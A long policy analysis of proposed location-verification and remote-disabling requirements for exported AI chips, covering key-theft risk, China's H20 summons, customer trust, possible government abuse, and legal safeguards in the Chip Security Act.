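Reber's distinction between functions the user controls and functions imposed on the user still matters for security. A phone lock protects the owner against a thief, and the owner can switch it off the same day if researchers find a serious flaw in it. A chip's kill switch must work even if the owner wants to turn it off, because the owner might be a smuggler. If a compulsory kill switch had a serious flaw, a data centre would have to keep running it until the manufacturer repaired it.

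Compulsory location software has a milder form of the same problem. A foreign cloud company required to run Fleet Intelligence can still remove it in an emergency, but doing so may break its agreement with Nvidia. A rule could solve this by letting owners suspend the software after a serious flaw is discovered and rely on on-site audits, which the Chip Security Act already accepts, until a fix is available.

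### What a stolen disabling key could cost

Suppose a kill switch covers one million chips, each of which rents for $2 an hour. An attacker steals the key and stops them all, and the issuer needs 72 hours to replace the key and restart them. The lost rental income is:

1,000,000 chips × $2 an hour × 72 hours = $144 million

This is less than 1 per cent of the $17.5 billion that the chips would earn in a year of continuous use. But rental income doesn't measure the harm to people who depend on the chips. A hospital might lose a system that reads scans, and a bank might be unable to detect fraud. The figure also holds only if the chips restart undamaged. The CAIS Action Fund's implied value is $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so permanently disabling a million chips would destroy equipment worth $36 billion to $50 billion.

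The loss depends heavily on the design. In the table, the chips under licensed operation have 90-day permissions with evenly spread expiry dates, and nobody holds a spare permission. If an attacker blocks all renewals for 72 hours, about 33,300 permissions expire during that time, and those chips are idle for an average of 36 hours.

| Design and attack | Chips stopped | Average time idle | Lost rental income |
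|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch with one key for all chips | 1,000,000 | 72 hours | $144 million |
| Same kill switch, but the issuer restarts the chips faster | 1,000,000 | 12 hours | $24 million |
| Kill switch with separate keys for 20 equal groups, one of them stolen | 50,000 | 72 hours | $7.2 million |
| Licensed operation with renewals blocked | About 33,300 | 36 hours | $2.4 million |

If every owner renewed 20 days early, as in the earlier example of a data centre in Malaysia, the same attack on renewals would stop no chips. Nobody has the data to estimate how often any of these attacks would succeed, so the table compares the size of the losses, not the overall risk.

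#### Making an attack less likely

The issuer can keep the signing key in an offline device that signs commands without revealing the key. Requiring signatures from several organisations also makes key theft harder, but it can slow recovery if the same organisations have to approve the restart. A design could let any one of them cancel a stop command, but a smuggler would then need to corrupt only one organisation to restart a diverted chip.

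These measures protect the key but not the firmware that checks it, which the Juniper intruder would have attacked. To guard against a substituted key, the manufacturer could publish the firmware's source code and a digital fingerprint of every release. Outside researchers could then confirm that the firmware on customers' chips matched the version they had reviewed. Reviewers also have to follow how the code actually runs, because Juniper's certified software passed every test while skipping a crucial step.

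#### Limiting the damage

Using separate keys for different regions or customers reduces the number of chips that one theft can affect. It also gives the issuer more keys to guard, which may make it more likely that at least one is stolen. The separation works only if the issuer stores the keys apart, because a thief who finds them all in one place can still stop every chip. Slowing chips instead of stopping them would also reduce the loss, and a command that the issuer can reverse is much safer than one that permanently damages the hardware.

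Delaying the command's effect could prevent many losses. If chips waited 48 hours and warned their owners before stopping, honest owners would report a false command, and the issuer could cancel it with a separate key before any chip went idle. The delay would weaken enforcement only slightly, since it would give a smuggler two more days of use from a chip, or about 0.1 per cent of a four-year working life.

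Hospitals and other critical users would still need a backup, such as a second provider or a manual procedure, as they already do for power cuts and ordinary network failures. An exemption for critical equipment would reduce the danger to patients, but it would be hard to apply in a shared data centre where a hospital's software runs on the same chips as other customers' work.

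## Whether customers would stop trusting American chips

The main evidence for the claim that mandated tracking would drive foreign buyers away comes from China, whose government cited American tracking proposals when it questioned the safety of an Nvidia chip. But China also wants its companies to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, so its actions are a poor guide to what other customers would do.

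### China's summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but it could have led to a formal cybersecurity review. If the H20 had failed that review, government agencies and state-owned enterprises could not have bought it.

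The regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement did not identify a flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

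By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Later that month Nvidia told investors that it had shipped no H20s under its new US licences. It estimated that it could earn $2 billion to $5 billion from the chip that quarter if geopolitical issues eased, Capital Brief reported. But in November Jensen Huang said that large orders "never materialised", which he attributed to geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*.

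### Washington's proposals and Beijing's own aims

American politicians gave the regulator material for its accusation. In May 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told Reuters that the technology for building location tracking into chips "already exists". The week before the summons, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the use of location verification. Geopolitechs regards these plans as the regulator's key reason for acting. The regulator also complained about remote shutdown, which the Chip Security Act does not require but Representative Foster had proposed.

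Beijing also had its own reasons. In 2023, two years before the Chip Security Act, it failed the American memory-chip maker Micron in a cybersecurity review, and some Chinese companies had to remove Micron's products. Ten days before the Nvidia summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 also rose after two members of Trump's cabinet called it outdated and said that selling it would restrain Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

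The H20's limited performance may also have mattered. In December 2025 Huang said Nvidia could not sell degraded chips to China because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

Beijing's treatment of the more powerful H200 suggests that fear of tracking was not decisive. China let three of its largest technology companies buy the chip while the Chip Security Act was still before Congress. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes the decision as balancing China's AI needs against the growth of its own industry. H200s bound for China must also pass a US inspection, according to PolicyRisk's *What NVIDIA Corporation told the SEC could break it*, a summary of the company's filings. A government that mainly feared American tampering would have had good reason to refuse the chips.

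Sales to China nevertheless remained small. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Yet Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, The Standard reported. Chinese restrictions or the 25 per cent US tariff on the chips could explain much of that gap. Investors also backed domestic replacements. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose 500 per cent on their stock market debut in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025).

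Washington's proposals most likely gave Beijing a public justification for a policy it already favoured, and they may also have affected when it acted. CSIS treats the episode as an early example of how embedded security features provoke a backlash, but nobody has shown that the H20 contained such a feature. Chipmakers can fairly say that talk of tracking was enough to cause them trouble, but if so, rejecting the bill would not protect them from similar accusations.

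### The trackers hidden in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, including Dell and Super Micro servers with chips from Nvidia and AMD. The report, carried in The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relies on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the supply chain. They said the authorities tracked only shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

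The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even inside the servers. Another source had seen images of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. BIS typically takes part in these operations. American investigators have used such trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme.

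A manufacturer may not know that its chip shipments are being tracked, so it may truthfully deny involvement. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* says that to install trackers, investigators need either a warrant or the company's consent, and that with a warrant they don't have to tell the company. A customer who buys a chip with no location function therefore cannot be sure that nobody is tracking the delivery.

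A disclosed location check is easier to trust than a hidden tracker in one respect, because the buyer can find out in advance what it reports and to whom. But investigators would still want hidden trackers for shipments that might never reach a data centre, so a suspicious buyer could face both. A hidden tracker is also targeted, and the buyer can remove it, whereas a mandate would apply to every covered chip for as long as the customer used it.

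Customers have known about the trackers since August 2025, and none appears to have publicly cancelled an order over them. Nvidia's sales to AI cloud, industrial and enterprise customers were 195 per cent higher in the quarter ending in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Growth that fast rules out a general collapse in demand, but it could hide smaller losses abroad because the category includes American customers.

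### What different buyers have said and done

#### Chinese companies

Many Chinese AI companies still want American chips, whatever their government says about the chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026) reports that they were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres shortly before the Commerce Department restricted remote access in November 2026. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying.

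Culper Research alleges that China still accounted for more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites the claim. Culper is a short-seller, an investment firm that profits when the shares it bets against fall, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

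This demand suggests that performance matters more to these companies than their suspicion of American technology, but they might still object to tracking in chips they owned. A location check on a chip in Malaysia reveals nothing about the Chinese company renting it, but the same check on a chip that a Chinese bank had installed in Beijing would give an American company information about the bank's premises.

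#### Southeast Asian data centres

Singapore and Malaysia have responded to American concerns by offering to cooperate. On 17 November 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government could facilitate US checks on companies there, and the next day Malaysia's trade minister said data-centre operators should comply with the new American rules, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Both spoke just after Washington had restricted their supply of chips, so they may be willing to tolerate more than they would like in order to keep buying them.

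Similarly, Nvidia reportedly told Southeast Asian cloud companies that they must join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This is the clearest known case of tracking as a contract term. There are no public reports of a company giving up partner status to avoid the tracking.

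Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies, so its resistance is weak evidence of how an honest customer would react to a location check.

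#### Gulf states and American allies

There is no public evidence that a Gulf buyer has objected to location checks, negotiated a contract to exclude them or cancelled an order because of them. CSIS lists the Middle East among the regions where customers may look for other suppliers but gives no example.

CSIS relies on a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet, to judge how allies might react. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have abandoned or reconsidered purchases, partly because they feared the US could control the jet through its embedded software, but also because of cost and a wish for strategic independence. Because that fear is about outside control, the comparison is more relevant to remote disabling than to location verification.

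CSIS also says that the Clipper chip led European and Asian companies to market rival products and cost American companies sales, but it does not estimate the losses. It expects chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if customers lose trust in American chips. They would need a product good enough to replace an Nvidia processor, and CSIS does not name any AI chip order they have won because a buyer distrusted American chips.

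European cloud companies that use Nvidia hardware face practical questions about how the new checks will work, according to TecnoAndroid, which reports no lost orders. Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, argues that the Chip Security Act's ambiguous language could harm the American chip industry. It is reasonable for buyers to worry about this ambiguity, since they need to know when planning a data centre what the US government might require after the chips arrive.

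### Sales that verification might make possible

Supporters of location checks reply that, for some customers, the alternative is a ban or a slow licence application. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 cost Nvidia $2.5 billion in sales in one quarter, and the company expected to lose another $8 billion in the next, according to the Taipei Times (2025). No comparable figure exists for sales lost to tracking.

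Without reliable verification, buyers may face licence requirements like those in the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026. For more than two years, companies in Singapore and several other countries had been able to buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

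The rule separately requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. An analyst it cites said an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

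Location checks could spare honest buyers some of these burdens if Washington accepted them in place of a licence, but the rule does not appear to allow this. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will consider applications from the five countries case by case, taking into account each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement. A Malaysian company that could prove the location of every chip would still have to apply, while an American competitor next door would not. That difference could damage trust in the United States as a supplier. Location checks also do not address the remote-access part of the rule.

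Six companies argued that verification would be good for business in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They said the Chip Security Act would make customers and manufacturers confident that they were obeying the rules, which would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets.

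The signatories sell the kind of technology they recommend. NBC News describes GeoComply, Multibeam, Fortaegis and the other signatories as specialists in tracking shipments of sensitive technology, and says they would probably benefit from the bill. GeoComply already checks users' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel. GeoComply's paper *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* promotes using the technology for export controls. The OECD's headline *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) could give the impression that chipmakers had endorsed the bill, but their trade association opposed it. The letter's prediction of higher sales deserves as much caution as the chipmakers' prediction of lower sales. NBC News mentions no customer who promised to buy more chips if they came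 with a location check.

### What would settle the question

Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds gives researchers a chance to measure how customers react, by comparing those companies' orders with orders from foreign buyers who do not have to use it. If orders had been growing at similar rates in both groups, but over the following year rose by 10 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second, the gap would be evidence that the requirement put buyers off, even though sales had risen in both groups.

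Europe would be a better place for this comparison than Southeast Asia. The November licensing rule took effect in Southeast Asia only 11 days before Nvidia announced its requirement, so a fall in orders there could be due to either.

Researchers would need to look at orders and cancellations, because revenue could be misleading. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell a departing customer's allocation to someone else and lose no revenue. Lost customers would reduce revenue only when supply caught up with demand. Researchers would also need to know which customers had left. If shell companies stopped ordering because they could no longer divert chips, location verification would be working as intended.

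Even a clear result would not fully answer the trade associations' objection, because a customer might accept tracking as one of Nvidia's terms of sale and still object to it as a government mandate. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the comparison after the Chip Security Act took effect, perhaps between countries where the Commerce Department required a signal from the chip and countries where it accepted audits.

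The comparison can't be made yet. Nvidia has not said when its requirement will start or which chip generations it covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Its published results also combine neoclouds with industrial and enterprise customers. Nvidia could release the order figures without naming customers, and buyers could publish contracts or tenders that exclude tracked chips.

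## Whether governments would abuse or widen the power

Even if no hacker could break into a tracking or disabling feature, the people authorised to use it might misuse it. Critics fear that the US government could use location records to watch foreign companies, and that a duty to report where chips are could grow into a requirement that they can be disabled remotely. Washington could then threaten to disable chips to pressure allies or punish users it dislikes, and other governments could demand the same power. Location records alone make surveillance possible, but a government can only threaten to disable chips that have a disabling function.

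### Surveillance through location records

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that companies would prove where their chips are and that the timing check would not enable government surveillance. That is a fair description of the timing check, but Huizenga's June 2026 revision of the bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips and demand information for it from anyone who helps to design, make, sell, distribute or physically guard them. The revision does not limit how long Commerce may keep the records, which other agencies may see them or how the records may be used.

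A register of chip locations would contain commercially valuable information. If a French cloud company moved 20,000 chips to a new site in Norway, American officials could learn of the expansion from the register before competitors knew. The revision applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act, which shields much licensing information from public disclosure. That protects the French company from its competitors, but it doesn't stop officials from using the information for another purpose.

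### Four cases of remote denial

Suppliers have cut off customers' technology from a distance before, or reportedly could have. None of the best-known cases involves an AI chip.

#### Looted tractors in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported in May that the thieves could not start the machines because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed businessman, and it is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer locked them. It is also unclear how long the lock held, since the thieves had reportedly found people to try to bypass it.

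The case favours remote disabling because the lock protected an owner against theft. No known rule specifically governed the lock's use, but the owner had no reason to object. But in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere over its control of its software, alleging that it withheld full repair software from farmers and so made them depend on its dealers.

#### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

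In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch manufacturer ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could remotely disable ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down. The companies declined to comment, and nobody is known to have used the function. TSMC owns the machines, but no public rule establishes whether TSMC, ASML or a government would decide to disable them.

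Congress is close to giving the US government a slower form of control over machines that customers already own. Eastland reports that the Match Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned such servicing. A machine would run for a while without maintenance, but its owner would depend on the US government's permission to keep it working.

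#### The prosecutor's Microsoft account

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's investigations of the United States and Israel. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had lost access but said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The public statements do not make clear who disconnected him.

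The president made the key decision, because American companies risk penalties if they provide services to someone under sanctions. He acted under an emergency-powers law that lets him impose sanctions without a court's approval. In July a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement of the order against two American human rights advocates on free-speech grounds, but the ruling did not restore Khan's account. The International Criminal Court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, according to Handelsblatt.

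#### Satellite service in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack in 2022. Musk replied that the service had never been active there and that he had refused a request to switch it on, and Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a separate shutdown during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

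Reuters had also reported in February 2025 that American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this too. Whichever account of the 2022 events is right, the owner of a private company made decisions that affected military operations, with no public rule on when he could refuse service. The Pentagon's 2023 contract for Starlink service in Ukraine gave the US government a formal role but did not give Ukraine control.

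### Leverage over chips already delivered

The US government can already put pressure on chip buyers. The Commerce Department can block or allow advanced chip exports without consulting Congress, as The Standard notes, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to lead Commerce to deny more licences.

But refusing an export licence affects only future deliveries. Suppose an allied country buys 50,000 AI chips a year and uses each for four years, so it has 200,000 in operation. If the United States stopped exports, the country would lose a quarter of its chips in the first year as the oldest ones wore out. If every chip had a kill switch, the United States could disable all 200,000 in a day. It might never have to carry out the threat, because the ally would know what it could lose.

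Licensed operation would give an ally more warning, since chips would keep running until their permissions expired. But it could also allow ordinary sanctions to stop chips. If the president sanctioned a foreign university, an American issuer would probably have to stop renewing the permissions for the university's chips, just as American companies had to consider what services they could provide to Khan. The chips would then stop even if nobody had accused the university of smuggling.

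Unlike remote disabling, a location check does not let the government shut off installed chips. Officials could still misuse it by refusing a buyer's next shipment because of an unexplained failed check, particularly if the buyer could not challenge the result.

### Whether a duty to report would grow

Some supporters of tracking want to go further. Foster's *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* presents location-proving circuitry and "collaborative GPU licensing" as parts of one programme.

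The Chip Security Act could lead to calls for a stronger law. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out, the act would reveal where diverted chips were but would not let anyone stop them from running. If location checks found 2,000 chips in Shenzhen and they kept running, Foster would have a persuasive example to use in arguing for his licensing bill.

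#### What Commerce could do without another vote

Commerce's study of further mechanisms must cover methods of preventing "unauthorized use", so it could lead the department to licensed operation. Under the June revision, the department may then require any improvement it finds appropriate.

The bill's clause on kill switches would not prevent this, because it does not stop Commerce from requiring a kill switch under its other powers. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told lawmakers before the March committee vote that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. If the committee version used the same wording as the drafts before and after it, FDD Action overstated the clause's effect.

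Regulators have widened a surveillance mandate before. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to support wiretaps. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and some internet telephone services, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. The extension covered more companies but did not give the government the power to shut down their networks. Moving from checking chips' locations to disabling them would be a larger change than that extension.

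#### Evidence that the mandate is narrowing

The drafting history of the Chip Security Act is evidence against the fear that the government's power would steadily grow. Huizenga's August 2025 text would have let Commerce consider improvements that served any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate. The June 2026 revision dropped that open-ended aim but added others, such as ensuring American technology leadership and responding to industry feedback. The sponsors also removed the study of ways to modify smuggled chips and made further requirements optional.

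Political support for controls has grown since then. Ahead of Huang's December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland, though the bill she backs covers only certain data-centre chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. That should help Foster get a hearing, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and the president could veto a licensing bill. Attaching it to a defence bill, as the Chip Security Act's sponsors have done, would be easier.

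Rejecting location checks would not remove the pressure for licensing, since Foster proposed both before Congress had a location bill. The checks would make licensing more practical, because an issuer needs to know which chips to refuse. They could also make licensing less necessary if they greatly reduced smuggling. Governments could therefore widen the power, but that risk is a stronger reason to write firm limits into the bill than to reject every form of location check.

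### Legal limits and missing capabilities

Congress cannot prevent a later Congress from changing a statute, so a few words in a future defence bill could turn a ban on kill switches into a requirement. If chips already had the function, the government could use it as soon as the law changed. Otherwise, the manufacturer would first have to write and test new firmware, and owners would have to install it.

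The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple shows how much it can matter whether a company already has the tool a government wants. The FBI wanted to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple had no software that could remove the phone's protections, so the FBI obtained a court order requiring the company to write it. Apple challenged the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. If the software had already existed, Apple could not have argued that the government was forcing it to build a new product.

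Leaving a capability out of a chip is not a permanent safeguard, because the chipmaker can add functions through a firmware update and a government might order it to do so. But such an update would take time, owners might notice it, and some could refuse to install it. The June revision would also apply any new requirements only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so they would not directly affect chips that stay where they are.

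This is a strong argument against building a kill switch, even one that the law forbids anyone to use. It also applies to storing location data. If the operator records only whether a chip passed the location check and deletes the measurements, a later government cannot search them for another purpose.

### Demands from other governments

A chipmaker that could disable chips for the US government would find it harder to tell other governments that it couldn't do the same for them. China might require the same power over Nvidia chips in its territory, or a government facing protests might demand that Nvidia disable chips used by an opposition newspaper. No government is publicly known to have made such a demand about AI chips.

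Governments have, however, sought access to foreign companies' products. In early 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted backups of users around the world. Apple had no existing way into these backups, so it could withdraw its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of building one. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, though later reports described a narrower order covering British users.

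Governments could make similar demands for location records. The June revision asks Commerce to take into account laws in some countries that require companies to store data locally. Storing the records in those countries might satisfy the laws, but it would make the records easier for local police or intelligence agencies to seize. An operator that kept only pass or fail results would have little to hand over.

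Some foreign demands would be reasonable. Malaysia, for example, might insist that nobody disable chips in its hospitals without its consent. That would protect Malaysian patients from an American mistake or threat, but a corrupt official could also use the veto to protect a smuggler.

### Legal and institutional safeguards

#### Limits on purpose

Congress could limit location records to investigations of suspected export violations and require the Commerce Department to delete each record within a fixed period after the chip is retired. It could also replace the clause on kill switches with a ban on requiring them under any export-control power. Officials would then need a new law to require them, which would at least force a public debate.

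A limit that refers only to "national security" would constrain the government much less, because presidents have used that phrase to justify measures against allies as well as adversaries. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration cited national security to impose tariffs on Canadian steel.

#### Court review

People usually use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask American courts to overturn an agency's decision, but they would not be able to use it here. Most export-control functions are exempt from its sections on judicial review, as Justia's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) shows, and the June revision would extend the exemption to chip security. The main export-control law of 1979 also had such an exemption, according to the National Academies.

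The exemption also removes the usual duty to consult the public on new rules, but the June revision restores much of it by requiring draft rules and public comment. Companies facing civil penalties can still get an agency hearing, and a court could still consider some claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal authority. But the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a Malaysian data centre would have less protection than the American advocates who challenged the sanctions order.

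A customer might have more success suing in its own country's courts. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A lawsuit would be less useful to a hospital whose chips had already stopped, so any law that allows remote disabling should require a judge's approval first, except perhaps in a narrowly defined emergency.

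#### Published logs

The government could publish how many chips it had checked, reported or disabled, and why. It could withhold the details of a case until the investigation had ended, to avoid warning a smuggler. The June revision requires reports to Congress on the mechanisms, but those reports may have classified annexes, and the revision does not require a public record of each use.

Chips could be designed to reject any stop command without proof that the issuer had entered it in a public log, which would make secret use harder. Web browsers use a similar method. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has generally rejected newly issued website certificates that do not appear in public logs, which helps website owners find false ones. A log would make secret misuse against a small customer easier to detect, though it would not stop a government from abusing its power openly.

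#### Control split between countries

Requiring several organisations to sign a command is a weaker safeguard if one government can give orders to all of them. If Commerce, Nvidia and an American auditor each held a key, US sanctions law would bind all three. An ally would have real protection only if a foreign court or regulator held one of the required keys. Washington might reject that arrangement, because the foreign body could block action against a genuine smuggler.

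#### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, would make Congress vote again to keep the mandate. The June revision has none. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, Commerce's required reports on improvements would end in 2031, but the location requirement would continue.

Expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress let several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapse in 2020. But when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act came up for renewal in 2024, Congress extended it and widened the range of companies that could receive orders. After the 1979 export control law lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its controls in force for most of the next 17 years. An expiry date for chip controls would therefore need a clause preventing the president from using emergency powers to continue them.

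### Whether a private scheme protects customers better

Nvidia requires some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, with the results available for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This tracking scheme has no statutory basis. The table compares it with the June 2026 revision of the Chip Security Act.

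| | Nvidia's scheme | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | Nvidia, through its terms of sale | Commerce, after consulting the public, or Congress |
| What the government can see | Identity and location data during audits | Whatever the final rules require, and possibly a permanent register |
| Remote disabling | The current software cannot do it | The bill neither requires nor bans it |
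| How a customer can object | Negotiate, sue under the contract or buy elsewhere | Comment on draft rules, but with little access to American courts |

The software in Nvidia's scheme only reads data, which is a clear advantage for customers. The company also has a commercial reason to resist demands that would frighten buyers away. But while its chips are scarce, a small cloud company has little bargaining power and may have no comparable product to switch to. Nvidia could also give the government more data without the public consultation that a regulation would require.

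A private company can also be open to political pressure. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump lobbied it directly. Nothing suggests that Trump asked for customers' data in return, but the episode shows how informally a president can influence the company. Informal requests leave less for a customer or court to examine than a written order does.

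Contracts could reduce this risk. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would write the commitment into its contracts with European governments. Nvidia could similarly promise to challenge any order to add a disabling function, to tell customers about audits unless the law forbids it, and to give notice before collecting new data. Only customers with the money to sue could enforce such promises, and the promises could not override a valid law.

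A statute could protect every customer, including those too small to negotiate. Unlike a contract between Nvidia and a cloud company, it could also bind the government. The June revision gives customers public consultation, but it sets few limits on how officials may use location records and leaves little chance of court review. A customer concerned mainly about abuse would have good reason to prefer Nvidia's current read-only scheme to the June revision. But a law that banned disabling, limited the use of records and let foreign customers appeal would protect that customer better than either.

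## When the objections are sincere and when they serve commercial interest

Nvidia would lose sales if customers came to distrust its chips, so its warnings about kill switches and tracking serve its commercial interest. The warnings may still be true, and the people who issue them may believe them. But the company changed its account of smuggling and of its own tracking software between May 2025 and December 2026. Representative Foster also says Nvidia told him privately that it could do what its trade association called "potentially infeasible".

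### Whether a claim is true and why someone makes it

A critic who rejects Nvidia's warnings because Nvidia profits from them commits the genetic fallacy of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. A thief with the signing key for a universal kill switch could stop a million chips, and that risk is the same whether a chipmaker or an academic describes it. *Keys Under Doormats*, a paper by academics who had no chips to sell, makes a similar argument about access to encrypted data. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), some technology policy experts have also warned that compulsory location tracking would raise privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls.

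A sincere objection can still be wrong. For example, an engineer could honestly but mistakenly believe that a location check would weaken a chip. Researchers have to test the chip to find out whether the check weakens it. They also have to compare what a company has said and done over time to learn why it objects.

A chipmaker can have several motives for an objection at once. Nvidia's security staff may worry about stolen keys while its sales staff worry about foreign orders, and the executives who approve a public statement may care about both. Critics often accuse chipmakers of rationalization, which means giving a respectable reason for a position they hold for a different one. It is more useful to ask what a company would do if its motives conflicted, for example if a location check proved safe but drove away customers.

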